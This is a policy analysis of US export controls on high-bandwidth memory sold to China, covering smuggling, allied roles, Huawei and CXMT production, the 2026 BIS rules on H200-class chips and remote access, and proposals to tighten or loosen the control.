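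The price gives some indirect evidence. At $4,000 a stack, a processor with eight stacks would contain $32,000 of memory. Equipping 100,000 of these processors would take 800,000 intact stacks, costing $3.2 billion, and Stan notes that many stacks crack or warp on the way. Smuggling at that scale would be expensive and hard to hide, but a smaller trade could still supply valuable systems, including military ones.

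The $4,000 figure comes from one broker, but Reuters also reported in October that HBM in unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. The general market does not explain the increase well, since TrendForce describes a dip in ordinary HBM prices in 2026. One would expect a large premium in China if the control made HBM scarce there without stopping the trade completely.

Finished processors also reach China despite export controls. Authorities in Taiwan charged nine Nvidia employees, including a senior manager, with smuggling the company's B300 processors to China, according to China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026). The charges are not proof of guilt, but Chinese military purchasing records also show continued demand for restricted Nvidia chips.

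A loose memory stack is about the size of a fingernail, so it is easier to hide than a server full of processors. But it is also much harder to use. Anyone with electricity and the right software can use a smuggled server, while a stack must first be packaged with a processor, which only a few Chinese companies can do.

Chinese companies can also use advanced processors without smuggling them, by renting time on processors in other countries, without any HBM entering China. Renting does not help Huawei, which needs physical HBM stacks to build its own processors. Controls on HBM therefore limit Chinese chip production more effectively than they limit China's overall use of advanced computing.

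BIS has limited means to stop either trade. CSIS notes that the agency has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on companies to check their own customers. Officials know where most HBM is made because there are only three major makers, but they know much less about where it goes after designers, distributors and packaging companies have handled it.

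### South Korea and other governments

The HBM control depends mostly on American law, even though South Korean companies supply most of the memory, and it covers Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. The US control on processors has a more direct basis because Nvidia and AMD, the main foreign suppliers of AI processors to China, are American.

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington strong leverage over the two Korean companies, which need American tools to run their factories and could face heavy penalties for breaking the rule. But it has almost no effect on a company that already ignores American restrictions. CSIS reports that the United States does not expect Chinese companies inside China to comply with its similar rule on chipmaking equipment.

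South Korea does not need to put HBM on its own control list for the American rule to work, and it may prefer not to. US officials told CSIS they hoped an exemption from the equipment rule would encourage South Korea to join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in controlling chipmaking machines. CSIS thought Seoul might instead be comfortable leaving its companies subject to American law, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against South Korea. The same reasoning could apply to HBM.

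Under this arrangement, the control depends on decisions in Washington. If the United States relaxed it as part of a trade deal, Samsung and SK Hynix could resume sales unless South Korea had a rule of its own. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis noted in 2025 that Beijing was asking for looser limits on HBM in trade talks, rather than access to lithography machines or TSMC.

Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan matter mainly for other parts of the supply chain. Japanese and Dutch companies sell machines that CXMT needs, and Taiwanese companies package HBM with processors. The December 2024 US rules exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, from certain equipment restrictions. The list left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which all play important roles in the equipment industry. CSIS found that none of these five had adopted equivalent equipment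 controls.

The exemptions affect how quickly China can make its own HBM. Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell some older lithography machines to China, and CXMT can use them to make more advanced dies by exposing the same layer several times, though more slowly and with more defects. BIS also left CXMT off the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that American companies need a special licence to supply. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. The allies have thus been more cautious about restricting the machines than the United States has about the memory.

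An agreement through Wassenaar would give the control a broader legal basis, but it is not achievable. Russia can block new listings and is in country group D:5, so it would have to approve an international listing of memory that the United States is trying to keep from it.

The deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement also affects the European Union's control list, which draws on the international regimes. Governments can still act outside Wassenaar, as Japan and the Netherlands did with chipmaking equipment. But the EU has no major HBM maker, so a European listing would have little direct effect on the supply to China.

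Even a Wassenaar listing would leave gaps. Taiwan and Malaysia are not members, though Taiwan packages many AI processors and Malaysia receives a large share of South Korea's HBM exports. Each member also decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so South Korea could list HBM and still approve sales to Chinese companies that the United States would refuse.

### Is HBM the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips?

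*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) named HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output in a year, and that China's growing HBM production will not be enough to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

Companies' behaviour in late 2026 supports this view. Huawei asked some customers to find their own memory. CXMT decided to begin production even though it would have to discard or rework most of its output. The Chinese AI chip designers Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose, according to Reuters. Cambricon's latest sales also fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

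Some of these price increases would have happened without the control, because a worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM also raised memory costs in 2026. HBM also may not remain the main limit on Huawei's processor production. Huawei relied partly on logic dies it had stockpiled from TSMC, and once they are gone, SMIC's output could become the scarcer input. More HBM would then add less to the number of processors Huawei could make.

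A shortage of HBM at Huawei also does not necessarily mean a shortage for Chinese AI companies in general. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. As AI Frontiers points out, Chinese companies that buy it get more memory bandwidth than most Chinese processors offer, without importing any HBM separately. AI Frontiers defends allowing these sales while controlling HBM, arguing that the controls keep Huawei from competing with the American processors. That is a reasonable commercial strategy, but it weakens the claim that the memory itself is too dangerous for Chinese buyers to have.

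Critics of the control have a good argument that it helps CXMT. A Chinese processor designer that could buy from SK Hynix would have little reason to choose CXMT's memory, which costs more and performs like the previous generation. The control gives CXMT customers it could not easily win otherwise, and filling their orders lets it practise on real products. CXMT also raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), partly to expand production, when it listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, according to The Investor.

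The restrictions have also encouraged work on alternatives to HBM. Chinese companies have made several sample chips of three-dimensional DRAM and are developing products with customers. Sohail reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are more cautious, because a niche product could disrupt their profitable existing business. If the technology succeeds, China could lead in it instead of following the Korean companies through each generation of HBM.

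China's HBM programme began before the US restrictions on finished HBM took effect on 31 December 2024. CXMT was already making HBM2 in 2024 and began developing HBM3E as early as that year, according to people who spoke to Reuters. American officials had signalled the restrictions in advance, which may have encouraged CXMT to hurry, but China had wanted to replace foreign chips long before that. Selling China as much HBM as it wanted would probably have slowed CXMT's sales more than its research.

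The equipment controls also offset some of the boost CXMT gets from its protected market, because orders and money help less if it cannot buy the best machines. AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT had probably acquired enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would find it harder to expand production or develop newer generations.

So far, the control has hurt China more than it has helped. The shortage is visible in prices, product plans and Huawei's requests to customers, while the extra progress the control prompted at CXMT has not yet led to HBM production in volume. That could change in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E production. If CXMT achieves a yield close to SK Hynix's and can still get enough machines, it would remove much of the shortage. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told The Investor that CXMT's HBM capability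 was still "unproven at scale".

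## What does the criterion require of the design of controls?

Congress's directions to officials, including the one to consider foreign availability, affect how they should write a control as well as whether to have one. For example, if CXMT learns to make HBM3E at a good yield, a rule that BIS wrote during a shortage will cost foreign sellers money and withhold very little from China.

### From the legal tests to a rule

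Under the military-contribution test, a control should measure the property that lets an export strengthen another country's forces. For HBM that property is bandwidth right beside a processor, and BIS's measure, bandwidth per square millimetre, tracks it closely. But the measure ignores quantity. A university that wants eight HBM3E stacks and a company that wants eight million are buying memory of the same density, and only the company's order could add significantly to military potential. BIS can consider quantity only when it reviews a licence application, and its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers leaves little room to do so.

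A definition based on a physical property covers new products better than one based on a name. Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*, describes a Taiwanese memory designer that expects to ship a new kind of stacked DRAM in 2027. The stack is joined directly to the processor by hybrid bonding, which connects copper to copper without solder bumps. The HBM entry would cover such a stack if it were dense enough and sold separately. Once bonded to a processor, though, the stack would be exported as a processor. If more memory is bonded to processors, a control on separate stacks will matter less.

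Congress allowed controls only to the extent necessary, which is a reason to leave ordinary memory uncontrolled. The present threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre is well above the level of ordinary memory. Bandwidth on Nvidia's data-centre chips with graphics memory has grown by roughly 13% a year. At that rate, GDDR7, the ordinary memory closest to the threshold, would take about eight years to reach it.

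The purpose of the test requires officials to treat like cases alike, although neither the Act nor the Wassenaar criteria explicitly require it. If two exports make the same military contribution, they should face the same restriction unless officials can trace or limit one more effectively than the other. An unexplained difference in restrictions suggests that the control has some other purpose, and China could cite it at the WTO as a sign of bad faith.

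### Five ways to restrict memory

BIS has five main instruments, and it uses all of them against China's chip industry.

| Instrument | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the part | loose HBM | HBM inside processors; memory made in China | memory makers; civilian users of HBM |
| Rule on the finished chip | powerful processors and the memory in them | weak processors that carry a lot of HBM | chip designers, foundries, packaging firms |
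| Control on production equipment | China's future output | machines bought earlier or made in China | American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers |
| Entity listing | nearly all US-controlled goods sold to a named company | unlisted subsidiaries and front companies | its suppliers; buyers of its ordinary products |
| End-use or end-user rule | even ordinary goods, if the seller knows of a forbidden use | buyers who hide their purpose | sellers, who must investigate customers |

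An exporter can apply a threshold by reading a data sheet, as long as the threshold is based on a property the maker cannot relabel. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that CXMT had a 17-nanometre process when BIS set its limit for advanced DRAM factories at 18 nanometres, and that CXMT renamed the process 18.5-nanometre. BIS has since switched to physical measurements such as the area of a memory cell.

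Equipment controls are slow to take effect. Patel said that after the October 2022 rules, China's share of sales at the largest toolmakers rose from about 30% to the high 40s, because buyers found they could still get most of what they wanted. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS added that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of machines in advance. These purchases postponed the effect on memory output, and they also meant that the toolmakers lost much less business than they had feared.

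End-use rules fit the older reading of export controls best, because they forbid a sale only when it is linked to weapons or armed forces. But they suit memory badly, because the seller rarely knows the final use. A stack passes through a packaging firm, a chip designer and a data centre before anyone runs a military program on it. In the conversation with Schneider, Allen pointed out that BIS had put chip factories on the Entity List even though end-use rules already forbade supplying them. In doing so, BIS came close to admitting that the end-use rules had not worked well enough.

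Allen also saw two advantages in naming a company. Once a company is on the list, a lawyer's sworn statement that it makes no advanced chips no longer matters, and allied governments know exactly which companies worry Washington. But a listing covers only the companies it names. BIS wrote an Affiliates Rule to extend listings to majority-owned subsidiaries, then suspended it in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended.

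### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In January 2026 BIS made it possible for Chinese companies to buy processors about as good as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. Total processing performance, the measure of arithmetic speed in ECCN 3A090, must be under 21,000. Total DRAM bandwidth must be under 6,500 GB/s, counting HBM in the package and any graphics memory outside it.

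| Chip | Total processing performance | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The bandwidth limit can exclude a chip by itself. If Nvidia put six of the fastest HBM3E stacks beside the H200's processor, they would supply 6 × 1,229 = 7,374 GB/s. The chip would no longer qualify, even though its arithmetic would be no faster. BIS therefore accepts that memory can make a processor too capable to sell to China, something its older thresholds did not reflect.

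Being under the limits only gets an application considered. The exporter also has to satisfy BIS on several points:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule.
- Sales to China will not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips or take foundry capacity from American customers.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power, in that model, as American customers have.
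- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers, secures the site, and names any remote users from China and seven other countries.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.

The cap on quantity limits shipments to China to half the American quantity, or a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the cap more loosely, as reserving at least half the supply for the United States. The amounts could still be large. If Nvidia had delivered 1 million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. At six stacks each, those chips would contain 3 million stacks of HBM3E, nearly a quarter as many as Chinese companies stockpiled before the HBM control.

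One condition addresses how commercial models reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA). If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone they have not disclosed to BIS, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese company from training a model on rented H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does with its models. BIS would find it very hard to prove which chips a company had used.

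The rule applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan, so the company has to import them into America first, and President Trump announced a 25% tariff on such chips at almost the same time. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tariff exempts chips imported to expand American capacity. In practice, the tariff takes a share of the value of chips sold to China. That raises money but does not reduce what the chips would add to Chinese military power.

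BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that American demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, so if BIS applied the supply condition in good faith it "will not approve a single license" for H200s.

### Why sell HBM inside a processor and refuse it loose?

A Chinese company can now apply for an H200 with a real chance of approval, while an application for the six HBM3E stacks inside it faces a presumption of denial. This looks backwards if HBM is dangerous because of its bandwidth.

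The comparison is worse for the control if one counts what China gets from each stack. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks and provides about 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With 24 loose stacks, Huawei could complete three of these processors. Four H200s also contain 24 stacks, but they have 76% more computing power and twice the bandwidth of the three Huawei chips. Huawei could narrow the gap by using HBM3E in a newer design, but the H200 also includes a logic die, which Huawei would otherwise need to supply.

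BIS justified the January rule by citing the need to maintain America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. It did not explain why selling to China would help America keep that lead. The usual explanation, which AI Frontiers supports, is that sales of American processors take customers from Huawei, while the HBM control keeps Huawei's chips inferior.

A December 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers criticized this reasoning, arguing that the exports were good for Nvidia but not for the United States. It said the White House had misunderstood how AI works by borrowing from 5G the idea that selling hardware makes buyers loyal to software. The argument for dependence also applies to memory. If SK Hynix supplied Huawei, Huawei would depend on a product that Washington could cut off in a crisis, and CXMT would lose its protected market. An official who wants China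 to depend on foreign suppliers should at least consider selling it both chips and memory.

The better defence is that the two sales differ in what officials can see and what China learns. BIS can cap the number of H200s, have them tested and require the buyer to account for remote users. It has no comparable control over a Huawei processor once the memory is installed. Selling HBM separately would also give Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC more finished products to sell and more practice at making them, which could leave China with a stronger chip industry even if the memory sales later stopped.

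This defence is coherent under the strategic reading if the main danger is a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry in ten years. It fits poorly with the uses BIS described in 2024, such as cyberattacks and military planning, because an H200 is better at those tasks today than the Huawei chip the HBM would go into. BIS could reduce the inconsistency by reviewing small, traceable orders of HBM case by case. Its licence exception for older HBM already requires some packaging firms to return finished chips so the exporter can count the stacks.

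### What the November 2026 rule changed

Until November 2026, BIS mostly controlled where processors went rather than who used them over a network. Under a 2009 opinion, it did not count supplying computing power remotely as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced processors to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

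"Large" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Both 758 H200s and 758 H100s would exceed this threshold, even though the H100 has 30% less memory bandwidth, because the threshold is based only on arithmetic performance. The control also appears not to cover processors like the H20 that fall outside ECCN 3A090.

The rule barely changes the controls on HBM itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre control covers ECCN 3A090 except paragraph c, the HBM entry. This makes sense because a data centre has no use for loose HBM stacks. The main changes BIS lists do not alter the bandwidth-density threshold, the exclusion of finished processors or the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers.

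BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS does not mention memory in its summary of the rule, and loose HBM already needed a licence for fewer destinations than processors did. A loose stack can therefore probably still go to Malaysia without a licence unless the buyer has a Chinese parent. If the risk of diversion there justifies licences for processors, BIS ought to explain why it does not justify them for HBM, which Malaysia imports in large quantities.

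The rule affects packaging firms more directly. Until November, a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip in three ways. The chip's designer could have US approval, the foundry could package the chip itself and vouch for it, or an approved packaging firm could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that only the designer's approval now counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five added countries or in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5.

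The rule is meant to stop Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. It also burdens other companies. 이 notes that small designers without US approval were the main users of the routes it closed, and that six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, including Samsung. A legitimate start-up in Singapore must now get approval from Washington or have its manufacturer apply for a licence.

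These changes do not stop smugglers from moving HBM attached to worthless processors. The presumption covers logic made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with a non-planar transistor design, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. A smuggler needs only the cheapest processor, which an older factory can make.

### Proposals to tighten the control

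A rule based on the memory in a finished package would directly cover HBM smuggled on useless processors. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* describes workshops in Shenzhen that heat the packages and pry off the memory. BIS excludes a package from the HBM entry only if its dominant function is processing, so a stack attached to a useless chip arguably needs a licence already. But deciding the "dominant function" requires judgement, and a specification that exporters can measure would fit the Wassenaar criteria better.

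BIS could test whether a package counts as memory using numbers it already collects, by dividing the package's processing performance by the bandwidth of its HBM. The H200 scores 15,832 ÷ 4,800 = 3.3 and the H20 scores 0.6, while a package with a worthless processor would score close to zero. Packages below some ratio, perhaps 0.5, would count as memory. Smugglers could attach better processors to pass the test, but that would cost them more. The test would also catch some legitimate products, such as networking chips and field-programmable gate arrays with HBM, so BIS would need to exempt them. A minimum-bandwidth threshold would be simpler but would let through packages with a single stack of HBM.

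AI Frontiers proposes controls further back in the supply chain, on machines for hybrid bonding, for cutting dies apart with plasma and for measuring how well layers line up. Future generations of HBM will probably need hybrid bonding, so a control now could take effect before China has stockpiled the machines. The specificity limit counts against a control on hybrid bonding, since makers of flash memory and image sensors use it too. Chinese companies also already know a good deal about bonding wafers for flash, although stacking many thin DRAM dies is a different task.

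The same commentary urges Washington to get the Dutch government to ban servicing of ASML's lithography machines in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so the ban would affect equipment that Chinese factories already own, which export controls normally cannot do. The ban would also affect factories that make chips for cars and washing machines.

An Entity List entry for CXMT would be the quickest way to hold back Chinese HBM. BIS was considering one in May 2025, according to reports cited by AI Frontiers, but seems to have shelved it for diplomatic reasons. The case for a listing is strong on HBM alone, but CXMT also makes 9% of the world's DRAM, most of it for ordinary devices, and a listing would restrict supplies for all of it. BIS could instead require licences only for CXMT's HBM production lines, though CXMT might then move machines between lines.

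Other proposals concern enforcement. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS announce new controls with almost no notice, to prevent another rush like the one in December 2024, and that Congress raise the agency's budget by 60% to $303 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay whistleblowers out of violators' penalties. These measures don't widen the control, so they are easier to reconcile with the Export Control Reform Act than most other proposals. But short notice gives allies less time to agree, and Congress called multilateral controls the most effective kind.

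### Costs and ways to loosen it

The control cost Samsung more in 2024 than it does now. China then bought about 30% of Samsung's HBM, much of it older memory. Patel told Schneider that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E, so Samsung could not easily sell it elsewhere. By late 2026 Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, so a ban on Chinese buyers mainly changed who received it. SK Hynix and Micron also sell into a market short of memory. If the shortage ends, the control will again cost suppliers revenue, and Chinese customers lost to CXMT may not return.

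Consumers have little reason to blame the HBM control for expensive memory. AI Frontiers reports an estimated 50% rise in DRAM prices in the last quarter of 2025 and traces most of it to AI companies' demand for HBM, which led manufacturers to move production away from ordinary DRAM. Relaxing the control would add to that demand by letting Chinese companies order HBM as well. Restricting CXMT's equipment would also tend to raise prices, because it would limit a growing source of ordinary DRAM.

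BIS could loosen the control without repealing it. For example, it could drop the presumption of denial for small orders from civilian users such as hospitals, or extend the conditions in the January rule to HBM. In November, it made a similar exemption to the data-centre control for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or posts to show people, because officials judged that these did not pose the same security threat. The weakness of such exemptions is that the same data centre can run a recommender system at some times and train a language model at others.

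Congress could also change the policy. Morgan Lewis mentions a pending House bill, H.R. 6996 (the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act), among proposals that could ease or tighten controls on AI chips and related infrastructure.

The most thorough change, replacing the HBM entry with a rule on finished chips, would not work. BIS can restrict processors that American companies sell to China, but Huawei builds its own processors in China, where the United States has very little power to enforce its rules. HBM sold separately is one of the few inputs to those processors that still comes from abroad.

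### China's measures on memory

China has also restricted memory, mostly by controlling purchases and know-how. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that Micron products had failed a cybersecurity review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not publish the technical findings. Micron told investors that the decision put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. The ban covered ordinary memory, for which Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese makers offered substitutes, so Chinese buyers lost little.

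Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes a similar purchasing ban proposed in the United States, which would keep chips from CXMT, YMTC and SMIC out of products the federal government buys. Both governments justify these bans by the risk of relying on a rival's chips, not by the buyer's military potential. A purchasing ban can therefore be reasonable even for memory that meets none of the tests for an export control.

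China's draft licensing rule for flash-bonding and DRAM technology is closer to an American export control. Downing reports that it could threaten patent licences that Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed with YMTC. The rule would restrict a technique that foreign companies want from a Chinese one, and leave out finished products that foreigners can buy elsewhere, so it takes foreign availability into account fairly well. It is harder to see what denser flash storage contributes militarily, and classifying the technique as AI chip design does not show that it contributes anything.

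### When should HBM come off the list?

AI Frontiers argues that the United States should base its controls on the best chips China can mass-produce, and that BIS should regularly audit Chinese capabilities. The commentary favours tighter controls, but the same standard is a reason to lift controls on any item China can make for itself in sufficient quantity, because withholding it would no longer make a difference.

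A rough threshold for "sufficient" is 6.4 million stacks a year, the need implied by SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate of Huawei's logic capacity. As long as Chinese factories make fewer than that, every eight imported stacks could complete another processor. Above that level, imports would provide better memory but no additional processors. AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million for Chinese output in 2026 would exceed the threshold if it counts stacks but fall far short if it counts dies. An audit would have to resolve that kind of uncertainty before anyone could act on such an estimate, and the threshold will rise as SMIC expands.

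Older generations of HBM should come off the control list first. BIS could raise the list threshold from 2 to 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which it already uses in its licence exception. That would decontrol first-generation HBM and ordinary HBM2, which CXMT has made since 2024, and keep controls on HBM3 and HBM3E. But Huawei might then buy old stacks in bulk and use more of them for each unit of computing power. Officials should therefore raise the threshold only once there is evidence that CXMT is making HBM2 in volume, not just that it can make it.

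BIS already has a model for such a trigger. Under its end-use rules for supercomputers and chip factories, it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item that needs no licence "performs the same function". A similar clause for HBM would let a Korean seller present evidence that a Chinese product had caught up and would require officials to consider it, though it would not lift any controls automatically.
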